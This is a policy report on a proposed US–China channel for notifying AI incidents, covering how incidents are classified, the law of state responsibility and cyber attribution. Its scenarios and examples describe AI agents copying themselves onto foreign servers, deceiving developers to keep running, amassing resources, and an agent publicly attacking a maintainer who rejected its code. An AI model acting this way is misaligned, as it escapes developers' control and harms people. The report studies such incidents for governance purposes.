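# Notifying other governments of AI incidents: separating shared risks from state attacks

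## The idea of an AI incident channel and the US–China agreement of 2026

An AI incident notification is one government's message to another that an AI incident has happened or may be happening. An AI incident occurs when an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. States have long warned one another of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents as well.

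An incident channel is an agreed contact route, with a named office at each end (the point of contact) and procedures for what to send and when. A notification differs from the report that a company files with its own regulator. However, a government can pass on only what it knows, and much of what it knows about AI comes from companies.

Five kinds of incident could prompt such a message. The first is a malfunction, such as when an AI system that balances the load on a power grid misreads its sensors and blacks out towns on both sides of a border. The second is a loss of control, such as when an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers abroad and its developer cannot promptly shut the copies down. The third is a theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hackers who copy them from a developer's network can run the model without the developer. The fourth is misuse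 by a non-state actor, such as a criminal gang that uses a model to lock the computers of hospitals in several countries. The fifth is a state-attributed attack, such as when AI agents break into a country's water utilities and the country's investigators conclude that a foreign intelligence service sent them. A judgement about who carried out an act is called attribution.

Malfunctions, loss of control, theft by outsiders and criminal misuse are shared-risk incidents because no government intended them and both sides would want them stopped. In a state-attributed attack, the government being notified may be the attacker, so one proposal would exclude such attacks from the incident channel.

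### From a hotline to a notification channel

The idea of an AI incident channel predates the 2026 agreement. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argued for one shortly after American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva for their first talks on AI risk. He modeled his proposal on two Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Hotline Agreement of 1963 gave the two governments a direct line. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 covered what they should tell each other, including news of accidents with nuclear weapons and warnings of planned missile launches. For AI, Ruhl proposed a similar line, either new or part of existing crisis communications, and an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement." That agreement might also require each side to announce major training runs and the deployment of new AI-enabled military systems.

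Ruhl based much of his argument on two scenarios. In one, an American autonomous system malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that nobody ordered what the system is doing. In the other, China learns that an advanced model in a third country has begun amassing resources on stock markets and trying to reach systems linked to critical infrastructure, and the two governments may have only minutes to act together. Neither caller accuses the other side. Ruhl covered both civilian and military systems and offered no rule for deliberate attacks. He conceded that signing an agreement would not be enough, since China had ignored crisis lines before.

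Two years later, after the Beijing summit of May 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a more detailed version of the idea. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, provisionally recommends a light but formal mechanism. Elmgren and Koh preferred the word "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds regulatory and they wanted the messages to be voluntary. They considered existing lines inadequate because these lack technical experts, shared procedures and resilience to political quarrels, and can be slow. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries, for example, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

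Their definition of an incident is narrower than the general one. It covers a single, discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour "endangers human life or property" and which requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance degrades over months. It arguably also excludes a theft of weights that has not yet put anyone in danger, although Elmgren and Koh clearly want such thefts reported through the channel once the stolen model starts to spread. The definition does not specify who caused the event or why, so an attack by a state's hackers using an AI system would meet it as easily as a software fault would.

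What keeps state attacks out is one of seven guiding principles. As Elmgren and Koh have it, the channel should be:

1. bilateral, because the two countries lead in frontier AI, and a small membership keeps down coordination costs and competing agendas;
2. narrow in scope and in routine use, so that officials exchange only technical information about incidents but do so often enough to keep the line warm;
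3. voluntary and for communication only, with no enforceable commitments and no advantage to one side;
4. focused on shared risk, meaning misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders;
5. formally recognised, with provisions for renewal and steady investment by both governments;
6. in the hands of civilian agencies, since political shocks may disrupt military contacts more easily;
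7. open to change, so that the two sides can later widen the scope, coordinate more deeply or admit other countries.

The fourth principle ends with an exclusion: "Clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents should be handled through other mechanisms." The exclusion applies only when an incident is clearly adversarial and has been attributed to a state, so ambiguous events stay on the channel. The sentence does not specify whose attribution counts, how firm it must be, or what the other mechanisms are.

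Elmgren and Koh want the channel to carry factual, technical information and to exclude attribution, intelligence exchange and wider disputes over AI governance. Yet their rule for what it covers depends on attribution. Some other body must therefore make that judgement, and until it does, the officials using the channel have to treat the incident as shared. This could easily happen in one of their own examples, in which a compromised AI system launches cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in several countries. They don't specify who compromised the system, and in the first hours the officials might not know either.

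Elmgren and Koh expected American critics to worry that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it had with earlier bilateral mechanisms. They argued that the best safeguard is for both governments to fear the same things to roughly the same degree, and they saw signs of this. In the United States, the AI company Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model seemed to have changed the Trump administration's approach, which led to an executive order on the oversight of frontier models. In China, President Xi Jinping had singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern, and the national emergency plan of 2025 listed AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics. These examples are stronger evidence that both governments worry about AI than that they worry about the same incidents. The two governments also had no shared definitions. Elmgren and Koh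 pointed to existing schemes, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents, as a source of common vocabulary.

In a later IAPS proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body rather than a communication line alone. Its first function would be to develop shared definitions and taxonomies of AI risks and incidents. It would also routinely exchange information on risks, incidents and domestic governance, establish notification procedures, and hold consultations and reviews after incidents. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

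Notification is now one of several functions, which seems to make the design sturdier. Officials who have already debated what counts as a loss of control will understand an alert faster than officials who first meet the term during an emergency. The review function also lets the two sides correct a first message that turned out to be wrong. But the new body is less purely civilian. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives, and military and non-military cybersecurity representatives, while existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. The dialogue about shared risks would therefore include people whose daily work is hostile cyber operations.

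### What the two governments agreed

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Neither side's official summary of the summit explicitly mentioned their competition over technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. On 19 May, after the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

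The American account was more specific. Elmgren and Koh report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would start talks, probably within four to eight weeks, on a "protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. Trump mentioned "guardrails". Bessent's protocol would have addressed weight theft and criminal misuse, where neither government needs to suspect the other, but it was about preventing incidents rather than notifying the other government after they happen.

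On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would take place in September, before Xi visited the United States. According to the report, they would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. If so, no meeting had taken place within Bessent's window.

Talks followed on 20 September in New York, where Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. AI was added to a trade agenda. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence and doesn't mention an American proposal for a channel. US officials did announce plans for an incident line on AI risk before the two presidents met, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The three,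 who write for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, also noted on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

Late that evening the White House published its summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese text the next day as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both passages on AI. Each is three sentences long, and they are nearly translations of each other.

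| | The White House, 25 September | Xinhua, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
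| The channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The difference in name is smaller than it looks, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The American text therefore does not confine the channel to machines cleverer than people. Still, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House maintained the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text then kept the old one throughout, which suggests that the two governments are still some way from agreeing on what counts as an incident.

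The difference in verbs matters more. According to the American account, the dialogue already existed in September, while the Chinese wording could mean that it was still being set up. Both texts mention the "next" exchange, which suggests that both governments counted the New York talks as the previous one. The accounts do match on the channel. Both sides agreed to establish it, which does not mean that it exists yet. The ChinaTechNews.com headline likens the channel to the nuclear hotline, but neither official passage makes that comparison.

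Xinhua adds, after the eight items, that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The document thus covers military crises and AI incidents separately, much as IAPS recommends, but it does not define the boundary between them or say which part covers AI-enabled attacks. In another statement from those days, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). His phrase is broader than Bessent's in May because it could cover misuse by governments as well as by non-state actors.

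### From the September promise to Shenzhen

On 8 October, the Chinese foreign ministry gave no date for the November session. A Bloomberg reporter had asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the competent Chinese department, which she did not name, the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

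Bessent returned to the subject in New York on 10 November, nine days before the presidents were to meet again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports him saying that the two countries would keep competing over AI but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. ChinaTechNews.com's fuller version, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that the dialogue was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said they had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The article also reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September,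 he had been reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead.

Bessent's two aims imply somewhat different scopes for a channel. A channel for shared risks can exclude hostile acts, but one meant to prevent misunderstandings can't exclude them entirely, because the most important misunderstanding to prevent is a government mistaking an accident for an attack.

The channel may cover only incidents involving each country's own models. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrases the speech as saying that either nation would promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models". Read strictly, this would include an American developer's runaway agent but exclude Ruhl's misbehaving model in a third country. It is also doubtful whether a government could use the channel to ask about an attack that somebody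 had run on the other side's model. However, the phrase comes from a paraphrase, not an agreed text, so it is weak evidence of the channel's scope. The same paraphrase lists the channel among things the two sides "expect", which is consistent with the channel not yet existing.

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described warm gestures and unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. According to the Chinese summary, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The summary does not mention the incident channel.

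The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks but again does not mention the channel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

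None of these accounts shows whether the November session of the dialogue took place, or whether either government could send an alert today. They cover a leaders' meeting with trade and Taiwan on its agenda, so their failure to mention the channel is weak evidence that work on it had stopped. The evidence establishes only a promise, made in September and repeated in November. Trump and Xi have another chance to add to it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

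### What the public texts leave out

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two official texts omit these details too, and they have other gaps. In a hypothetical case that illustrates the gaps, engineers at an American company find late one night that an agent they were testing has copied itself to servers in several countries, including China.

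Their government would first have to decide whether this is worth a message. Both official texts use only the word "incidents", and "serious" comes from Bessent. A handful of idle copies might not meet the IAPS threshold, which would require danger to life or property and a need for an urgent, large-scale response. A lower threshold would bring earlier warnings but more false alarms. The governments have not published a threshold.

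Neither text names the office that would send or receive messages in either country. Elmgren and Koh suggested foreign ministries, supported by technical agencies, but the most visible American official is the Treasury secretary, and trade negotiators held the September discussion of AI. Mao's answer in October is weak evidence that the Chinese foreign ministry may not be in the lead, or at least did not want to speak for whoever is.

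The texts do not require the American side to send the message, or the Chinese side to acknowledge it, preserve the logs on the Chinese servers, switch the servers off or keep the news confidential. This may be deliberate, since the IAPS recommendations also reject enforceable commitments, on the view that a voluntary channel is easy for both governments to accept. Because no acknowledgement is required, an American official who gets no reply cannot tell whether the Chinese side is working on the problem, has misplaced the message or has chosen not to respond.

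The last gap concerns state attacks. By morning the engineers have found signs of an intruder, and some suspect that a Chinese security service set the agent loose. Under the IAPS rule, the case would leave the channel only once the hostility was clear and someone had attributed it to a state. The governments' texts contain no such rule. Read literally, a channel for "AI incidents" covers attacks as well as accidents, but the texts don't prevent either side from declaring the subject closed. American officials could keep using the channel, transfer the case to another one (a hand-off) or break off contact, and Chinese officials would have no agreed way to tell which they had done.

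## Sorting incidents by cause and by who is responsible

An official choosing a channel for a case such as the runaway agent on Chinese servers needs the answers to four questions. Was AI a cause? Did anyone intend the harm? If so, were they acting for a state? Does the harm, or the means of stopping it, cross a border?

### Four tests

AI is a cause of an incident if the harm would not have happened without it. This test is hard to apply because AI now plays a small part in many events. If a gang uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note, AI is not a cause, because the gang did not need it. Laws set different thresholds. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models and requires that AI "materially contribute" to the harm, with the EU's AI Act, which also counts indirect causes.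 Theft of a model's weights does not fit neatly into the test of whether the harm would have happened without AI, because hackers may not need AI to copy them. The test therefore has to count AI systems that someone has compromised as well as those that misbehave.

Only human intent counts in the intent test. If an AI agent deceives its developer to keep running, and nobody told it to, the incident is a loss of control. Carelessness doesn't count as intent, so if an engineer causes an incident by skipping a safety check, it is a malfunction. An incident is an attack if someone intended the hostile act, even if they didn't intend all its results. For example, if a spy agency sends an AI agent to copy a hospital's files and the agent shuts down the wards' computers, the incident is still an attack.

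Intent can be hard to establish. In February 2026, for example, an AI coding agent published a blog post accusing a volunteer software maintainer of bias after the maintainer rejected its code. Nobody identified the agent's operator. Gomez and colleagues concluded that without the operator's data they could not tell whether the operator had misused the agent or the agent was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its operator did not give it.

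The state test applies only when somebody meant harm, and a large body of law supports it. An incident can pass the border test either because its harm crosses a border or because the people who can stop it are in another country. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, defines cross-border AI harms as those whose impacts, scale or causal chains extend beyond one state's territory. One of her examples is a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. The patients who receive bad advice may all live in one country, while the developer who can correct the underlying model is in another. The runaway agent passes the border test before it has hurt anyone, because only people in China can switch off the Chinese servers.

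| Was AI a cause? | Did a person intend the harm? | For a state? | Does it cross a border? | Where the path ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any answer | Any answer | Any answer | Not an AI incident; existing cyber, health or disaster channels |
| Yes | Any answer | Any answer | No | Domestic AI incident; no notification needed |
| Yes | No, and the operator can promptly stop the system | Does not arise | Yes | Malfunction (shared risk) |
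| Yes | No, and the operator cannot promptly stop it | Does not arise | Yes | Loss of control (shared risk) |
| Yes | Yes, by copying model weights | No | Yes | Theft of model weights (shared risk) |
| Yes | Yes, by using or subverting an AI system | No | Yes | Misuse by a non-state actor (shared risk) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | State-attributed attack (another channel) |
| Yes | Unknown, or yes by persons unknown | Unknown | Yes | No category yet; origin unknown or disputed |

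Officials need not take the tests in this order. They can often answer the questions about AI and borders within hours, and those answers are enough to show that another government should be told about the incident. Intent and state involvement determine only which channel to use, and they usually take longer to establish.

### A framework that leaves intent out

Gomez and colleagues, most of them from a research programme called the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, designed a procedure for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. They collected 27 features that regulators and incident databases use to assess incidents, in AI and in fields such as public health and finance, and kept eight criteria. They excluded intent because, in their view, the need to contain an incident or warn others depends on the harm, not the motive. They also argued that assessors can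 rarely determine intent at the start and often still dispute it after an investigation. They had a precedent in the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, under which countries report a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

An assessor applies the criteria in order and reaches one of three results for each incident. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination. "Alert" means other countries should have the information or may need help. "Discard" means no international response is necessary.

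The first two criteria determine which incidents are assessed further. The assessor asks whether AI was in the causal chain and records high, medium or low confidence in the answer. The assessment ends here only if the answer is no with medium or high confidence. Otherwise, the assessor checks whether the incident falls in an excluded field. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own and defer to those in existing law, such as the AI Act's exemption for military systems.

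Three conditions lead to immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm:

- an AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
- someone has exfiltrated (copied out without permission) the weights of a model that would make serious misuse much easier, and nobody has confirmed containment;
- the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system.

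In such cases there is little time to act, and the harm is likely to be severe and permanent. The people who see the cause usually can't see the effects. For example, a developer who discovers that a model's weights have been stolen from its network can't see what the thieves do with them.

If none of these conditions applies, the assessor looks for related incidents. Incidents with a common technical cause, such as the same model or training data, form a cluster if they occur within about 30 days of each other. The window is about 60 days for incidents with a common context, such as companion chatbots from several companies, and 90 days for a common behaviour, such as flattery, in different models. The assessor judges the harm of a cluster as a whole. Each of ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, gets a separate severity score of 1 (negligible),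 2 (minor), 3 (substantial), 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic). A score of 4 or 5 for any kind of harm leads to escalation.

Less severe harm may still need foreign help to contain. Harm qualifies for escalation if it is confirmed in two countries. Harm that is still spreading across a border also qualifies if stopping it requires action abroad or if the damage is permanent. Otherwise, it produces an alert.

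When the harm is no longer spreading, the assessor considers whether it can be reversed at four layers: halting the process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and restoring the society around it. At each layer, *D* is the share that nobody can recover, from 0 to 1. If server companies switch off every copy of the runaway agent, *D* is close to 0 for halting the process. If the developer can never again direct or shut down the system, *D* is 1 for control and, by rule, for technical and social restoration too. Since nobody knows *D* on the first day, the assessor uses the highest value consistent with the first reports. Permanent damage in one country leads to escalation if it has consequences in others.

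Under the last criterion, a near miss triggers an alert if it would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly occur in other developers' systems or other countries.

### Ten real incidents

Gomez and colleagues walked ten incidents, and altered versions of them, through these steps. Five ended in escalation:

- a cyber-espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries;
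- sexualised deepfakes that users of xAI's Grok made at a rate of about 6,700 an hour;
- psychological harm among chatbot users;
- an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence;
- that campaign's effort to seed AI training data with disinformation.

Two incidents ended in alerts, the agent's attack on the software maintainer and an exposed database holding about 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents. The three discarded incidents were an alleged ricin plot in India, the Israeli military's AI targeting systems, and a Canadian school shooting before which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the police.

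The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events in which investigators could trace what the AI system did. It worked less well for slow harms. Nobody could say whether AI had caused any one user's crisis, and the severity scale had no suitable measure of distress. Two of the exclusions are also troubling. The military exemption removed the military case, which would have scored a 5, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a "refer out" route to another body. The procedure also excluded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. They ask whether such cases need a "hold for investigation" status, which would help any channel that receives early and incomplete reports.

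The researchers did all the scoring themselves and concede that other assessors might judge differently. Their own accounts differ in two places. They write in their overview that the espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation, but according to the case record it met none of the three conditions for that and was escalated because of its severity. They also write that the psychological harm did not reach level 4 in any category, although the case record gives it a 4. Neither discrepancy changes a result, but they suggest that assessors in Washington and Beijing, who have less in common than the researchers do, would sometimes disagree about a closer case.

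Investigators had linked three of the five escalated incidents to states, and Elmgren and Koh's rule would send all three to other mechanisms. The other two, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, built up across many separate interactions, so they hardly count as discrete events under their definition. None of the five would therefore clearly belong on the channel. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents to cover different risks, so the sample can't show how common each kind is. It also contained no theft of weights and no case in which a developer had lost the ability to shut down a dangerous model, the events for which a shared-risk channel would be most useful. Still, excluding state attacks would remove most of the escalated incidents in this sample.

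Detection is another problem for the state test. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state influence campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence services and journalists found them, so a channel that relied only on companies' reports would have missed them.

### When an act counts as a state's own

The standard legal text for the state test is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Courts and governments widely rely on the articles, although they are not a treaty.

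The clearest case is an organ of the state, such as an army, a ministry or an intelligence service, whose official conduct is always the state's own. The same applies to a person or company when exercising governmental authority granted by law, such as a private firm that runs prisons. Private people also act for a state if it instructs, directs or controls their conduct. A state can also acknowledge and adopt conduct as its own afterwards. In 1980 the International Court of Justice found that the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran had not at first acted for Iran, but that Iran's leaders had turned the occupation into an act of state by endorsing and continuing it. A gang's AI attack could become a state attack in the same way if a government took over the networks the gang had entered and kept control of them, though praising the attack would probably not be enough.

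Control is the most contested of these grounds. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels whom it had financed, trained, equipped and helped to choose targets. The court held that the United States would be responsible for the abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place, and that its support did not amount to such control. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including that support.

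The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal applied a looser standard in *Tadić* (1999). For an organised, hierarchical armed group, it required only "overall control", meaning that the state financed or equipped the group and also helped organise, coordinate or plan its military activity. The state did not need to direct each operation. However, the tribunal was deciding whether a conflict was international, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use the tribunal's test for state responsibility.

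The choice between the two standards could decide whether an AI incident is classed as a shared risk or a state attack. Suppose a security service gives an organised hacking group money, servers and a powerful model and helps to plan its campaigns, but the hackers run each intrusion themselves. If they attack a foreign water company, the effective control standard would probably class the attack as misuse by a non-state actor, and therefore a shared risk, while the overall control standard would class it as the state's act. Without an agreed standard, each government could choose the one that gave the classification it wanted. In practice, investigators often accuse a state without stating which legal standard they have met.

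### Runaway models and due diligence

When a private laboratory loses control of a model, this is normally not an act of the state. The laboratory is not a state organ, the law gives it no governmental authority, and no official told it to let the model loose. A licence from a regulator does not change this. According to the International Law Commission, state ownership alone doesn't either. The Commission treats state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they exercise governmental authority or the state uses its control to bring about the conduct. The answer would be different if an intelligence agency ran the model itself.

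The state nevertheless has a duty of its own. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court reasoned that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The judges accepted that controlling a territory does not prove that a state knows everything that happens there, but they allowed the injured state to rely on indirect evidence because it could not investigate on foreign soil.

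This is a duty of due diligence, so a state must make reasonable efforts but does not have to succeed. A government that knows a model is attacking foreign networks from its territory should warn the countries at risk and do what it reasonably can to stop the attack. If it did not know and had no reason to know, it has probably not breached this duty.

The Commission's other articles of 2001, on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, are more detailed. They concern lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad, including a small chance of disaster. A state should require prior authorisation for such activities, have the risk assessed, and consult the countries that might suffer. In an emergency it should notify them without delay and share the relevant information it has, although it may withhold information vital to national security or industrial secrets.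 Like the rules on responsibility, these articles are not a treaty. They cover only harm that arises through physical consequences, so a blackout caused by a runaway model would probably qualify, while purely financial losses might not. They also do not settle who pays compensation. Tran looks for models in nuclear and environmental law, such as liability without proof of fault and pooled funds, but expects rivalry between states to obstruct a global version.

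These older rules suggest that a government might sometimes owe a warning even if the US–China channel is voluntary, though no one has tested how they apply to AI. Once American officials had told Beijing that a runaway agent was on Chinese servers, Chinese officials could no longer claim they didn't know, and doing nothing would be harder to defend legally. This makes a notification more valuable to the sender, but it also gives a nervous recipient a reason not to acknowledge it.

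### Cases near the boundary

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to extort money from foreign hospitals. The local police know who its members are and leave them alone as long as they attack nobody at home. The state tolerates the gang but does not instruct or control it, so the incident is misuse by a non-state actor, although the government may well be failing in its duty of due diligence. The incident channel suits this case better than an accusation, because the victims' government can use it to send the addresses of the gang's servers and see whether the police act. A refusal would justify a complaint, but it would not prove that the state had ordered the attack. If the security service began choosing which hospitals to target, the incident would be closer to a state attack.

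A contractor who exceeds instructions is harder to classify. Suppose an intelligence service hires a company to map a foreign port's network, and one of the company's employees has an AI agent lock the port's computers for ransom. If the law had given the company governmental authority and the employee was acting in that role, the attack would count as an act of the state even though it exceeded instructions. For an ordinary contractor, the International Law Commission asks whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Extortion for private profit looks clearly beyond it, so the ransom attack would be a non-state crime, while the mapping would remain a state operation. The port's owners would see a single intrusion by the same people, and only the service and its contractor would know what the instructions had been.

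If an army's autonomous drone loses contact and flies across a border, the incursion is legally the state's own conduct, because an army is an organ of the state. The state may owe compensation even though nobody ordered the flight. The table still classes the incident as a malfunction and a shared risk, because nobody intended harm and the state test therefore never arises. This is sensible, since the other side urgently needs to hear that the flight was an accident. However, the defence channels that Godek and Elmgren preferred for such cases are more likely than a civilian office to reach the officers who have to decide whether to shoot.

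The Binance theft raises almost all of these questions. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea on 31 October, Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The bureau had worked with the Secret Service and the US tax authority's criminal investigators, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026).

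It isn't clear that the Binance hack was an AI incident. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports Binance's finding that the hackers used a fake interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the hijacked AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. Under Gomez and colleagues' filter, the case would go forward because the tool was part of the causal chain, and a loss of this size would very likely lead to escalation. Under a test of material contribution, the answer depends on whether the hackers could have succeeded without the tool. Binance's account also changed within days. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company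 first blamed an engineer's laptop and then found "additional points of breach", and that the attackers had destroyed tools and traces as they went.

The hackers stole for money, as ordinary criminals do, but their theft was legally an act of state if they belonged to a state organ or acted on its instructions. The same would be true of a theft of military secrets. American authorities describe TraderTraitor, their name for the operation, as a way for North Korea to raise revenue.

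Greig cites Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, as saying that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. The analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, and blockchain security experts estimated that about $3 billion had been frozen. On Barnhart's account, private criminals were handling the proceeds of a state attack within days, and the Chinese police might be able to reach some of them.

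In the table, the theft ends up classified as a state-attributed attack, which removes it from the US–China incident channel. But the United States was accusing a third country, North Korea, not China. If the channel excluded only attacks attributed to the US or Chinese government, American officials could have asked Beijing for help with the launderers. China might still be unwilling to receive an accusation against North Korea, its treaty ally, but the request would not need to include one, because Chinese police could act on a list of wallet addresses without agreeing on who stole the money.

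## How investigators establish who was behind an incident

The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft about two days after the money disappeared. Most attributions take much longer. Investigators have to link traces on a computer to a person, and often that person to a government, and each step tends to be less certain than the one before. Elmgren and Koh's exclusion of state attacks depends on these attributions.

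### From the first alert to an accusation

Suppose a water company finds that someone changed the settings on its pumps overnight. Its engineers look for signs of intrusion, such as a login from an unfamiliar address or a program that no employee installed, and work out how the intruder got in. They then compare the malicious code and the servers that controlled it with those from earlier cases. A match is only a lead, because hackers steal, sell and share tools.

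Next, investigators look for the operator, the person or group who carried out the operation. Working hours, language settings, payments for servers and careless logins to personal accounts can help identify the operator, and an intelligence agency may have intercepted the operator's messages. The operator may also have a sponsor, which is where the legal tests for state responsibility apply. Investigators can rarely tell from code whether those tests are met. A government can exploit this by giving the work to private hackers, so *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes correcting technical findings for how likely states are to delegate. Finally, the victim's government decides whether to accuse anyone in public and how much evidence to reveal.

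*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), the classic account of attribution, divides the work into three levels. Tactical questions concern how the intruders carried out the attack, operational questions concern the attack's overall design and the attacker's profile, and strategic questions concern who was responsible, why, and what to do about it. Forensic evidence can often establish how an intruder got in, but a motive is a hypothesis that investigators have to test. Rid and Buchanan therefore expect uncertainty to grow as the analysis moves from the technical to the political. They also argue that most findings are a matter of degree, contrary to the common view that investigators either solve a case or fail.

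An intelligence tip or a tense political situation may lead officials to suspect an attack before anyone has found a technical sign of one, and their suspicion can then guide the technical analysis. But a company that sees no obvious harm may never pay for a full investigation, so an AI agent that enters a network, copies a few files and leaves could easily escape attribution.

### Technical, political and legal attribution

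A security company, a president and a prosecutor can all name an attacker, but they rely on different evidence and have different purposes. Technical attribution relies on forensic traces. It may identify only the means of an attack, according to the *Glossary* of the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research database that tracks attacks and the accusations that follow them. For example, the hackers may have been working for hire and their client may remain unknown.

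Political attribution is an accusation by public officials, usually in a speech or press release. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* notes that it usually comes with less proof than technical or legal attribution. Legal attribution is meant to lead to a prosecution or a formal declaration that someone has broken a norm, so it usually includes evidence that others can check.

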